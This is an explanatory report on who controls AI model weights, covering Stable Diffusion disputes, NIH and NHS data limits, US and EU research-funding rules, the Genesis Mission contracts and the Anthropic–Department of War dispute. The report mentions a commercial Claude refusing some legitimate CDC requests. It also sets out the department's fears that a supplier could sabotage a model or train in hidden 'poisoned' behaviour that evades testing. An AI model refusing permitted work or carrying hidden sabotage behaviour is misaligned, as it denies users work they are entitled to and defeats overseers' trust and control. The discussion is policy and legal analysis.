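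In October 2022, Runway published the next version, 1.5, on Hugging Face, and Stability asked for its removal. In *Legal issue(s)*, a post on the model's page, Hugging Face employee julien-c wrote that Stability had called the release "a leak of their IP". Hugging Face didn't know what agreement, if any, the two companies had. While it waited for a formal legal request, it marked the rights as disputed, said it might disable the page, and asked both companies to reply in public.

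Runway's chief executive replied that version 1.5 continued the work by Esser and Rombach, pointed out that the model had an open licence, and denied any breach. He also thanked Stability for "the compute donation to retrain the original model". If Stability donated the computing power without conditions, it had no obvious claim to the results. Stability's lawyers then withdrew the request, and Hugging Face closed the discussion without reporting a reason.

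Stability's claim looks weak on the public evidence. Paying for computers doesn't make a company an author, and the licence for the earlier versions let people modify and redistribute them. Stability would probably have needed a promise from Runway not to publish, and neither company has made one public. There may still have been one, because a donor can attach conditions to a gift.

In another Hugging Face discussion, *Legal issue(s)*, a person with works in the training data argued in 2023 that nobody had shown that CompVis alone, the Munich group, could license versions 1.1 to 1.4 of the model. Neither CompVis nor Hugging Face replied in the discussion.

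Once Stable Diffusion attracted lawsuits, Stability had an interest in showing that it had played a smaller part. Getty argued in London that Stability was responsible for the versions on the CompVis pages, and cited Stability's emails about "our" model. Stability answered that it had supplied computing power and announced the launch, while CompVis had published the weights. The judge agreed, finding that the emails were consistent with a collaboration and that the links on Stability's website only told people where to find the files. In English law, funding or even commissioning an infringing act doesn't make a company directly liable for it. Stability remained responsible for the versions it offered through its own online services.

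The judge didn't decide whether Stability shared liability with the researchers, because Getty had expressly declined to argue that. Getty had also dropped version 1.5, which the judgment calls "unofficial", from its case. Stability's role in its next release, version 2.0, was clearer. The company had hired Rombach by then. It trained the model from scratch, published the weights on its own pages and was named in the licence as a copyright owner.

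Version 1.5 stayed on Runway's Hugging Face page for almost two years. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that a dataset used to train it included hundreds of items of child sexual abuse material. *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (IEEE Spectrum, 2024) is a first-hand account by safety experts who asked Hugging Face why it still hosted the model and soon found that the page had disappeared. Hugging Face told them it had not removed the model and referred them to Runway, which didn't respond. Stability had tried to take down version 1.5 as its own property in 2022, but now stressed that it had neither released nor maintained the model.

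The removal had little effect on the supply of copies. People had downloaded the model from Hugging Face more than six million times in the preceding month. It was still available on another site, Civitai, along with hundreds of models derived from it, and copies reappeared on Hugging Face. *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, an archive page by ZXC172 that was still online in July 2026, attributes the removal to Runway and links to a file with the same hash as the original. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so a match shows that the copy is identical.

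A lawsuit in California has since raised the question that Getty left out. On 2 July 2026, EVOX, a company that licenses photographs of cars, sued three Stability companies, Runway, Hugging Face and the art website DeviantArt. EVOX Productions' *Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2026) alleges that Stable Diffusion's training data contained links to at least 103,957 of its photographs. The complaint describes the model as a collaboration between Stability, Runway and the Munich researchers, though EVOX didn't sue the university. It also alleges that all the defendants acted in a joint venture or common enterprise, and that each exercised control and contributed resources.

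These are allegations, and the case looks stronger against some defendants than others. EVOX accuses DeviantArt of copying its photographs for training, but it also quotes DeviantArt's technology chief as saying that the company "did not fine tune" Stable Diffusion. The direct infringement claim against Hugging Face concerns a separate dataset with 225 of the photographs, not the hosting of the model. If a court accepted the joint-enterprise argument, however, a company that contributed only computing power could share liability for a model. Such a company would have good reason to insist on a say over publication before lending its machines.

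### Data custodians who restrict a finished model

An organisation that controls access to data can restrict a model even if it didn't train the model and doesn't claim to own it. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) oversee repositories of human genomic data that researchers can use only with approval. Approved users agree not to share the data, or anything the agreement defines as a derivative of it, with anyone outside their approved request unless they have written permission.

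NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*, a March 2025 notice, applies this agreement to AI. It classes generative models trained on the data, including their parameters, as "Data Derivatives". Researchers may train such models for approved projects, but they may share the weights only with collaborators who are also approved users. They may not keep the weights when the project closes, although they can apply to renew the project. NIH is concerned that a model might disclose the genomic data it was trained on.

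The restriction comes with access to the data, so it applies no matter who paid for the training. A drug company could sponsor a university project, negotiate an exclusive licence on terms like Carnegie Mellon's, and still be unable to receive the weights because it wasn't an approved user. When the project closed, the university would have to delete a model it owned. Sponsors and universities need to check the data agreement before they divide up the results.

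NIH has to trust researchers to delete their copies. The rule also treats a generative model that has memorised nothing the same as one that can reproduce a person's genetic sequence, and after deletion nobody can rerun the model to check a published result. The rule is defensible as a temporary precaution, because researchers can't always tell in advance what a model will reveal.

NIH presented the rule as an interim measure. In May 2025, NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) invited suggestions for limiting leaks while promoting innovation. That December, NIH (2025) proposed a wider policy for controlled-access data. Consultation on that draft ended on 18 March 2026, according to NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026). As of December 2026, the agency doesn't appear to have issued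 a final policy.

NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, had firmer control over a model called Foresight because researchers trained it inside the organisation's own secure computing environment. They trained it on the records of 57 million people to predict events such as heart attacks and hospital admissions. Ball (2025) reports in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* that the project used Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. But only approved researchers could work with Foresight itself, and its weights stayed in NHS England's environment.

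NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* names University College London, King's College London, several hospital trusts, a research consortium and public funders as contributors. Amazon's cloud business and the software company Databricks were among the technology partners.

The partners announced the model in May 2025, and by 4 June NHS England had paused the project while its data protection officer investigated. Family doctors (GPs) had objected through a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners. Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reports that the committee hadn't known researchers were training an AI model on GP data collected for Covid-19 research. The committee asked NHS England to stop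 processing the data and refer itself to the data protection regulator. In the Royal College of GPs' *RCGP raises concerns over Foresight AI through Joint GP IT Committee* (2025), the college's chair referred to GPs' role as data controllers, which makes them legally responsible for how others use their patients' records.

The parties disagree about whether Foresight was properly approved. NHS England said that a GP advisory group had reviewed the data-sharing agreement, but the campaign group medConfidential disputed this in a complaint to the regulator. medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025) argues that the advisory group's discussions in 2020 and 2021 concerned a general Covid-19 agreement, and that work on Foresight began only in 2023. medConfidential found no review of Foresight in the published minutes and believes that Health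 Data Research UK, the charity coordinating the research, approved the project through its own process.

Both accounts may be accurate, since the advisory group could have reviewed the general agreement without considering an AI model. According to medConfidential, NHS England later abolished the separate approval process, and its own advisers then examined the projects waiting in it and declined to support most of them. This is one side's account, but it suggests that the problem went beyond Foresight.

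The complaint also disputes that the records were anonymous. NHS England had replaced names, addresses, birth dates and NHS numbers with a code, but all of a patient's medical events remained linked. For instance, the dates on which a woman gave birth to three children would almost certainly be unique to her, and anyone who recognised them could read the rest of her medical history. If the weights retained such details, releasing the model could expose patients even if the original records stayed secure.

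NHS England could stop the project because it had custody of the model. According to medConfidential, NHS England had refused every request to take Foresight out of the secure environment, so the universities had no outside copy to continue with. The GPs had no such power and objected only after training on their patients' records had begun. A pause prevents further use but doesn't remove what the model has already learned. NHS England does not appear to have published the outcome of its review, so it is unclear whether it will use, retrain or delete Foresight.

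## Models made with government research money

NHS England could pause Foresight because the weights were on its own machines. An agency that pays for research elsewhere usually has less control, because the university or company that receives the money trains the model and keeps the weights. The agency has only the rights that its funding terms reserve. In the United States, the best-known of these terms come from a 1980 law about patents.

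### Patents under the Bayh-Dole Act

Before 1980, some US agencies claimed the inventions they paid for, some left them to the researchers' institutions, and others had no clear rule. *Academic Technology Transfer* (Contreras, 2022) cites an estimate that industry had licensed only 5% of the 30,000 patents the government owned. The Bayh-Dole Act was meant to get more inventions into use by letting institutions keep title to what they invented with federal money.

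The institution reports the invention to the agency and then has two years to decide whether to keep title. If it keeps title, it must apply for patents, and the government may take title in any country where the institution fails to apply. The institution can also lose title by reporting the invention or making its decision late. When the institution keeps title, the government gets a permanent, free, non-exclusive licence to use the invention or have others use it on the government's behalf. Universities must share royalties with the inventors and spend what remains after expenses on research or education.

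The government can also "march in", which means forcing the owner or an exclusive licensee to license the invention to someone else on reasonable terms. The patent clause in the Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) allows this if the owner isn't taking effective steps to put the invention to use, if health or safety needs remain unmet, if federal rules on public use require it, or if an exclusive licensee breaks a promise to manufacture in the US.

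No agency had used march-in rights in more than forty years, and agencies had rejected the few petitions they received, according to JD Supra's *Are University Patents at Risk of Appropriation by the Government?* Under draft guidance from the Biden administration, an unreasonable price could also have justified marching in. Jones Day's *Unintended Consequences* (2026) notes that the Government Accountability Office reviewed that draft in February 2026.

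Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened to use these powers in a letter to Harvard University on 8 August 2025. MBHB's *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause* explains that the letter relied on two parts of the Act. Lutnick planned to license Harvard's patents to third parties, and to take title wherever Harvard had reported an invention or claimed title too late. CBS News reported that Harvard had until 5 September to list its federally funded patents and show that it had complied. An official told the network that the patents could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

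Quarles' *March-In Rights Revisited* suggests that the letter may have been mostly symbolic, because universities already report most of this information to a federal database. Zhang's *Commerce Moves to Take Cut of Research Patents* (2025) reports that Harvard had not responded publicly by late October. Neither side appears to have announced an outcome since. The threat to take title was more serious for Harvard than the threat of march-in, which would have given it competitors but left it owning the patents.

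Lutnick also wanted half the profits from university patents that came out of federal research. Zhang reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of Lutnick's department, then issued a funding call that might require recipients to pay royalties or share revenue. A contract term like this could apply to income from a model even if no patent covered the model.

### Whether weights count as an invention

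Bayh-Dole covers anything that "is or may be patentable or otherwise protectable" under US patent law. A new way of training a model can meet that definition, but the weights probably can't because they are just numbers.

Suppose a university patents a training method that it developed with a federal grant, and uses the method to train a model of protein structures. The government would have a licence to use the method, and march-in rights could extend that permission to a rival company. Neither would get the weights, so each would have to pay for its own training run and find its own data. A patent might also cover running the trained system. The licence would then let the government run it, but the government would still need a copy of the weights.

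March-in also can't keep a dangerous invention out of use. Even the "health or safety" ground only allows the government to add licensees. An agency worried that a model could help someone make a pathogen couldn't use this part of the Act to restrict it.

### How two words decided who owned an invention

The government's rights under Bayh-Dole depend on whether the institution obtained title from the researcher. In *Stanford v. Roche* (2011), the US Supreme Court considered a case in which a researcher had signed two conflicting agreements.

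Mark Holodniy joined Stanford University around 1988 and signed a form in which he "agree[d] to assign" his inventions to Stanford. The university then sent him to Cetus, a small company, to learn a technique for copying DNA. To get in, he signed a visitor's form under which he "will assign and do[es] hereby assign" to Cetus whatever he invented as a result of his access. He spent nine months there and helped devise a way to measure HIV in blood. Back at Stanford, he and his colleagues tested the method, partly with federal money. Stanford obtained written assignments from them and secured three patents. Roche later bought the relevant assets from Cetus and sold HIV tests, and Stanford sued Roche in 2005.

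A lower court had treated Stanford's form as a promise to transfer rights later and the Cetus form as a transfer in advance, so Holodniy had no rights left to transfer when he signed the later assignment to Stanford. Stanford argued that the federal funding gave it title automatically. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the Bayh-Dole Act lets an institution "retain" title, which means the institution must already have it. Contreras writes that the Act did not protect Stanford from the consequences of how it had drafted its form.

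AI researchers face the same risk when they visit a company to use its chips or data. For weights, what the visitor's form covers matters as much as the verb it uses. A form that transfers only "inventions" may leave out the weights, while one that transfers "all data, models and results" could give the company a claim to a model that a federal grant partly paid for.

### Copyright and data under federal grants

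A separate rule for federal grants covers copyright and data. Under the current text of *Intangible property* in the eCFR, the recipient may hold the copyright in works it develops under the grant. The agency keeps a free, irrevocable right to reproduce, publish or use those works for federal purposes, and can require the recipient to put them in a public repository. If copyright doesn't protect weights, this part of the rule gives the agency few rights over them.

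The data provision looks more useful. It lets the government "obtain, reproduce, publish, or otherwise use the data produced under a Federal award", and let others use the data for federal purposes. It doesn't depend on copyright, and the word "obtain" gives the agency a right to a copy. Weights are recorded numbers produced by the funded work, so an agency can reasonably argue that they count as data. A university could reply that the provision covers research records and that a trained model is a product. The rule doesn't define "data" for this purpose, and no court appears to have decided whether weights qualify.

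The rule defines "research data" only for requests under the US freedom of information law. A member of the public can use such a request to get the data behind published findings that an agency relied on to make a regulation. If an agency based a pollution limit on the output of a university's model, someone might use this route to ask for the weights, although trade secrets are exempt.

The recipient also needs approval to encumber intangible property acquired under the grant, for example by pledging it as collateral for a loan. The rule doesn't require anyone to test a model before publishing it. Its only mention of security is about the people and organisations that supplied the data.

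### Rights levels in defence contracts

Defence department grants follow the same copyright rule, according to eCFR's *Intangible Property*. Under another set of rules, reproduced by CustomsMobile, defence grants to companies also include the government's patent licence, march-in rights and a licence to copyrighted works.

Defence contracts, as opposed to grants, use a more detailed system for software and technical data. The government's rights depend on who paid for development:

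| Who paid | The government's rights | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Government only | Unlimited | Use, publish or share for any purpose |
| Both | Government purpose | Use and share for government work, but not for commercial use; normally unlimited after five years |
| Contractor only | Limited (technical data) or restricted (software) | Mostly internal use |

The middle level normally applies whether the contractor pays 1% of the cost or 99%, although the two sides can negotiate something else. The two sides are supposed to apply this funding test to the smallest part of the product that they can practically separate. Contractors also have to mark what they deliver, because the government may treat unmarked material as free of restrictions.

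These rules don't mention weights. A weights file could count as software, because it makes the model work, or as technical data, because it is a record of numbers. The classification makes little difference with fully public or mixed funding, but for a privately funded model it determines which restrictions apply. Either way, the government needs a delivery clause to get the file. When agencies buy access to finished commercial models, other terms apply, such as the General Services Administration's AI clause.

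### Terms written for AI: the Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is a US programme to speed up science with AI. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, and the Department of Energy runs it through its 17 national laboratories. The department's sample contracts, published in July 2026, define an "AI Artifact" to include models with their "architectures, parameters, and weights". They require the partners on each project to divide the rights in these artifacts. This avoids having to decide whether weights are inventions, works or data.

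Recipients negotiate one of two sets of data rights. Under the open version, the government has unlimited rights in everything the recipient delivers. Under the proprietary version, the recipient can keep the model confidential for an agreed number of years, after which the government's rights become unlimited. The sample agreement between a laboratory and its partner sets this period at five years.

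The proprietary version also requires recipients to get approval before transferring rights or non-public data to an organisation controlled from a country of concern, such as China or Russia. For two years after the project, they also need approval for transfers to organisations controlled from any other foreign country. Neither restriction applies to a free licence to the general public. Unless export-control law prevented it, a company could therefore publish its weights for anyone to download, including people in China, but would need permission to license them privately to a French firm during those two years. If a company gets into financial trouble and the department sees an unmanageable risk of a leak to a country of concern, all rights under the contract end immediately.

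### A private model fine-tuned with public money

Suppose a company spends $200 million of its own money training a general model, and a national laboratory then spends $5 million of Genesis money fine-tuning it on the laboratory's fusion data. Public money has paid for about 2.4% of the total.

The Department of Energy offers three ways to divide ownership of the new weights. Under the first, the party that developed the weights owns them, which here is the laboratory. Under the second, both parties own them. Under the third, the company owns the weights, the laboratory owns the architecture and training code, and each gives the other a free licence for government purposes and for the project.

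None of these ownership options gives the laboratory rights to the original model, although the new weights contain most of it. The laboratory may use the original under a revocable licence during the project, but needs a separate licence afterwards. The sample agreement offers the department and the laboratory a perpetual licence to the project's models, but under the first ownership option any use of the new weights stays subject to the original model's licence. The laboratory could therefore own the fusion model but have no clear right to run it. It can avoid this by negotiating a lasting licence at the start or by choosing an open-weight model with permissive terms.

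Under an ordinary grant, the government could argue that the new weights are data produced with its money and ask for a copy. The grant rule doesn't address the private model inside them. Under a defence contract, the government's rights could depend on how engineers fine-tune the model. If they change the whole model, the result is probably a mixed-funding product, and the government gets government purpose rights to all of it. If they instead train an adapter, a small separate file of extra weights that modifies the original model, the government would have unlimited rights in the adapter but only limited or restricted rights in the original. The adapter might then be useless to the government without another licence.

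Patents on the fine-tuning method are subject to a different test. According to the University of California's contract manual, the government claims an interest in any invention that someone conceived or first made to work in a project with some federal funding. That claim extends to inventions from private projects that supplement a federal one, but not to those from separate projects that are only closely related. A university with both federal and private sponsors needs to define each project precisely before work starts.

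### Safety reviews and compulsory release

The Genesis data use agreement has more safety terms than ordinary grants. If a model could help with designing pathogens, making chemical weapons or attacking infrastructure, the partners must try to provoke harmful behaviour from it and assess its safety before anyone outside the project uses it. They may restrict access to high-risk models or decide not to publish them. However, the agreement sets no pass mark and doesn't name an independent person to decide whether a model has passed. The company and the laboratory would assess their own work, and both may want to release it.

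A project can also use a shorter agreement without these terms. It requires the partners to claim copyright in the weights and release them under an open-source licence once the model is final. Each partner has 30 days to object in writing to a publication, but the other only has to consider the objection. The agreement requires compliance with export controls but has no clause on testing the model for dangerous capabilities, so the Genesis contract that makes public release compulsory is also the one without a safety review. The contract isn't limited to harmless models, though applicants might use it only for those. The main funding agreement has optional wording about resistance to attack and misuse, which the department could make compulsory for every model released this way.

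On 7 August 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) also announced its own series of open-weight science models, starting with Genesis-Science-1, which it is developing with the American company Arcee. The Department of Energy (2026) invites others to contribute data, tests and expertise, and checks each contribution for scientific fit, rights, readiness and technical integration before making a final selection. The department refers to "responsible AI" but doesn't describe a safety test that a finished model must pass before release. It leaves evaluations, isolated test environments and deployment controls to the institution that uses the weights. That is sensible advice for a laboratory, but other people who download the weights don't have to follow it.

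### European grants and supercomputers

Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme for 2021 to 2027, avoids the American problem of fitting weights into patent categories. Its rules define "results" to include data, know-how and information, whether or not the law can protect them. Trained weights easily fit that definition. They belong to the grant recipient that produced them, or to several recipients jointly if their contributions can't be separated. Unless joint owners agree otherwise, each may grant non-exclusive licences to outsiders after giving the others 45 days' notice and fair compensation. EU institutions get free access to results for non-commercial policy work.

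Some grant agreements also let the European Commission, or the EU body that awarded the grant, object to a sale or exclusive licence for up to four years after the project ends. The funder can object only if the buyer or licensee is based outside the EU and the countries associated with the programme, and the transfer conflicts with EU interests, which include competitiveness, security and ethical principles. The owner can't complete the deal while the funder considers it. This is a stronger safeguard than march-in because it can stop a transfer. But it doesn't cover non-exclusive licences, so it wouldn't stop a recipient from publishing the weights or licensing them to several foreign companies.

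Researchers can also apply for time on Europe's public supercomputers through EuroHPC, a partnership of the EU, member states and industry. EuroHPC generally leaves ownership of the results with the users. It expects users who get free computing time for open research to publish their findings, but they can publish a paper without releasing the model's weights.

One EuroHPC competition, the Large AI Grand Challenge, came closer to requiring open release. In 2024, four European companies won a total of eight million hours of chip time and €1 million. Each had to release its model under an open licence, at least for non-commercial use, or publish its research findings, which would let it keep the weights private. One of them, the Latvian company Tilde, released the weights of a 30-billion-parameter model in September 2025.

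The EU's AI Act applies no matter who pays for the training, but its strictest duties for general-purpose models normally start at 10^25 training operations. Even on fast chips doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, a quarter of the competition's chip time would provide less than a third of that:

2 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 operations per second ≈ 2.9 × 10^24 operations

A specialised biology model could be dangerous with far less training than this, so a public funder that wants such a model tested before release would need to require testing in its own funding terms.

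## Governments as customers: terms of use and the power to compel

A government that buys access to a finished model hasn't paid for its training, so it has no funder's claim to the weights. Its initial rights are those the seller's terms allow. But a government writes the rules for its purchases, decides which suppliers its contractors may use, and can sometimes order a company to supply it. In 2026 the US government tried to rewrite its standard terms for buying AI. It also had a dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over two uses Anthropic wouldn't permit.

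### Two drafts of a purchasing clause

The General Services Administration runs contracts through which other federal agencies buy goods and services. On 6 March 2026 it published *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a draft clause for its AI contracts. The seller or developer would keep the base model, while the government would own every "Custom Development", including any model fine-tuned specifically for the government. The seller would have to reserve that model for the government and delete every copy when the contract ended, unless the agency gave other instructions in writing.

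Ownership on these terms could be worth very little, because the draft doesn't expressly require the seller to hand over the fine-tuned weights before deleting them. It requires tools for exporting documents, conversation histories and other government data, but doesn't list models. Even if an agency got a copy, its licence to use the base model would end with the contract, the same problem as the laboratory with the fusion model. An agency can avoid this if the seller agrees to change the intellectual property terms in an individual order, which the draft allows.

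The licence caused more alarm in the industry because GSA described it as "irrevocable", but the full wording limits this to "for the duration of this contract". A seller couldn't withdraw the licence during the contract over a use it disliked, but the government couldn't keep using the model after the contract ended. The licence also covers access only "through agreed-upon methods", which could mean an online service that doesn't give the government a copy of the weights.

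Within those limits, the government could use the system for "any lawful Government purpose". The system "must not refuse" a request because of the seller's or developer's discretionary policies, although nobody would have to retrain the model or alter its weights. A seller would therefore probably have to drop its usage policy, the list of uses customers must avoid, and switch off filters that enforced it. Refusals trained into the weights could stay. In practice, these refusals are hard to separate from the usage policy, because developers often train a model to follow the same policies they put in their contracts.

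Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) points out that the clause would override a seller's own commercial terms and make the seller responsible for the developer's compliance. A company that resold another developer's model could break its government contract because of a policy it hadn't written.

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* describes these changes:

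| | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | AI capabilities sold through GSA | Language models that process government data, unless their role is incidental |
| Permitted purposes | Any lawful government purpose | The purposes and scope of the particular contract or order |
| Length of licence | The contract | The work defined in the contract or order |
| Foreign AI systems | Banned | General ban dropped, but no control by foreign governments |

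The licence is still irrevocable while it lasts, but an agency that bought a model to summarise benefit claims could no longer use it for intelligence work on the sole ground that the work was lawful. Venable doesn't mention any change to who owns fine-tuned models, so sellers shouldn't assume that GSA has changed its position on that. Comments closed on 3 August, and GSA doesn't appear to have issued a final version as of December 2026.

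### Anthropic's two refusals

GSA's March draft appeared a week after the government broke with Anthropic over much the same demand, permission for any lawful use. The fullest account of that dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, used special versions called Claude Gov. Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial one. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines attack people without human direction. The department accepted these terms for some time. It gave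 Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, the two sides discussed adding Claude to the department's own AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" language in every department contract for AI services, which left the negotiators little room for an exception.

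Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. According to Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Hegseth said the department might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on supplies for national defence, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

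Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, although Anthropic was to keep serving the department for up to six months. The formal designation followed on 3 March, based on a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic. A day later, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

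### The arguments on each side

The department's case starts from democratic authority. Voters elect the president and Congress, Congress makes the laws on war and surveillance, and the courts apply them. The department argues that if a military use is lawful under that system, an unelected company shouldn't be able to forbid it.

Suppliers' limits on use are also awkward in combat. Officers and a supplier could easily disagree about how much human involvement stops a missile defence system from being autonomous. According to Michael, Anthropic said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the bans. If every supplier wrote its own rules, the military would also have to remember which rules applied to which tool.

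The department also worried about interference. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, though Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports from the court record that the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during fighting if it thought the government had gone beyond what was acceptable. The department had no evidence that Anthropic had tried to do this. But military planners also have to consider what a supplier could do, and nobody can reliably find hidden behaviour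 by examining a model's weights.

Anthropic's case starts from a seller's freedom to decide what it sells. The department had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions, but argued that its product, which it had trained and tested, was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare.

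It objected to mass surveillance partly because AI can analyse information about Americans on a scale that lawmakers didn't foresee, so a promise to stay within the law protects people less than it seems to. This is a serious answer to the democratic argument, but an incomplete one, because updating the law is Congress's job, not a supplier's.

Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Before the designation, he had also confirmed that Anthropic didn't object to Claude's use in the operation its executive had asked about.

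The department had good reason not to buy a tool with limits it rejected, and Anthropic didn't dispute the department's right to stop buying. The legal fight was over everything the government did beyond that.

### The ruling in California

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had given the company no notice or chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic.

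The designation also did not meet the terms of the statute behind it, section 3252 of the federal code on the armed forces, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read the statute as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The department also broke its own rules, which require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The assessment came instead from Michael, who was responsible for research and engineering. The record contained no discussion of less drastic measures.

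Lin doubted that the department really feared sabotage. Its threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, and Michael had still been pursuing a deal after calling the company a threat. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using it.

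Anthropic lost its claim that the president's order violated the separation of powers, and some claims against agencies that had done nothing or taken only interim steps. The ruling left the department free to end its contracts and use other suppliers, and it doesn't give developers a right to restrict military customers. Under Lin's reading, a developer that insists on restrictions can lose the contract, but section 3252 doesn't allow the government to treat that insistence as sabotage.

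### Who controlled the delivered model

Lin's ruling relied heavily on facts about custody that the government didn't dispute. Anthropic's part in deploying Claude on the department's systems ended when it supplied the model to the department or a main contractor. After that, the model couldn't change by itself, and Anthropic couldn't access it, alter it or shut it down.

Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts. Claude Gov's monitor gave each prompt a risk score, but it couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. Anthropic also couldn't send small fixes as an ordinary software firm does, so it had to train a new model to replace the old one. The department and outside cloud companies tested each new model before approving it, and the department decided when to deploy it.

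The two bans were therefore, in the court's words, "a purely contractual limit". If the department had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would have had no technical way to stop it and might never have found out. Claude might have refused some requests because of its training, but Anthropic couldn't have added new refusals to a model already in use.

Suing would also have been difficult. Evidence of the breach would probably have been classified. Federal contractors usually bring contract claims against the government in a court that mainly awards money. Even if copyright protected the weights, Anthropic couldn't have used it to stop the government, because federal law generally limits a copyright owner to compensation when the US government infringes. Anthropic's strongest sanction was to refuse to supply the next model.

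These facts undermined Michael's main fear, that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. In March, Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Michael's second declaration, a week later, discussed only the risks of model updates. The government eventually argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version by training in a harmful behaviour that tests would miss.

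That risk is real in principle, because testers can try only a sample of the situations in which a model will be used, and a hidden behaviour might appear only in rare ones. But the same is true of any supplier's model, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI models of this kind.

The department's control had limits too. The department and its contractors ran Claude on systems Anthropic couldn't access, but that doesn't show that they could copy the weights to other machines or fine-tune them. A customer can run a model on a secure cloud service without getting a copy of the weights that it can take elsewhere.

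### The ruling in Washington

The department had also acted against Anthropic under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under that law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so two courts considered much the same events under different statutes.

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend this designation while it heard the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during an active conflict. On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the department.

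The wording of the 2018 law helped the department. Section 3252 covers only risks from an "adversary", but according to Bot Mutiny, the majority read the 2018 law to cover "any person" who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that this "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also rejected the free speech claim, reasoning that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation.

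Anthropic had said that it had no back door or remote kill switch. In answer to the custody argument, the majority of the judges said that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber".

This is the best argument in either ruling that custody isn't enough. Models improve so fast that a static copy soon falls behind, so a military that wants the best models has to keep going back to the companies that train them. But every developer shapes its models through training, so the argument would apply equally to any company that replaced Anthropic.

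In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read "manipulate" alongside the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it means deliberate deception. She warned that, on the majority's reading, the next supplier must accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words point to a different kind of threat.

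The department argues that stopping its own purchases of Claude would not have been enough, because its contractors might build Claude into their own products, and ending a contract with Anthropic wouldn't remove it from those products. The majority accepted that examining every contractor's use would be slow and expensive, and that Hegseth could choose a "clean break". Lin, considering the other statute, had noted that Michael's memorandum never raised this concern and that ordinary procurement rules can also restrict subcontractors.

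On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force until a court rules otherwise, even though Lin has set aside the other designation.

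### What the Defense Production Act could compel

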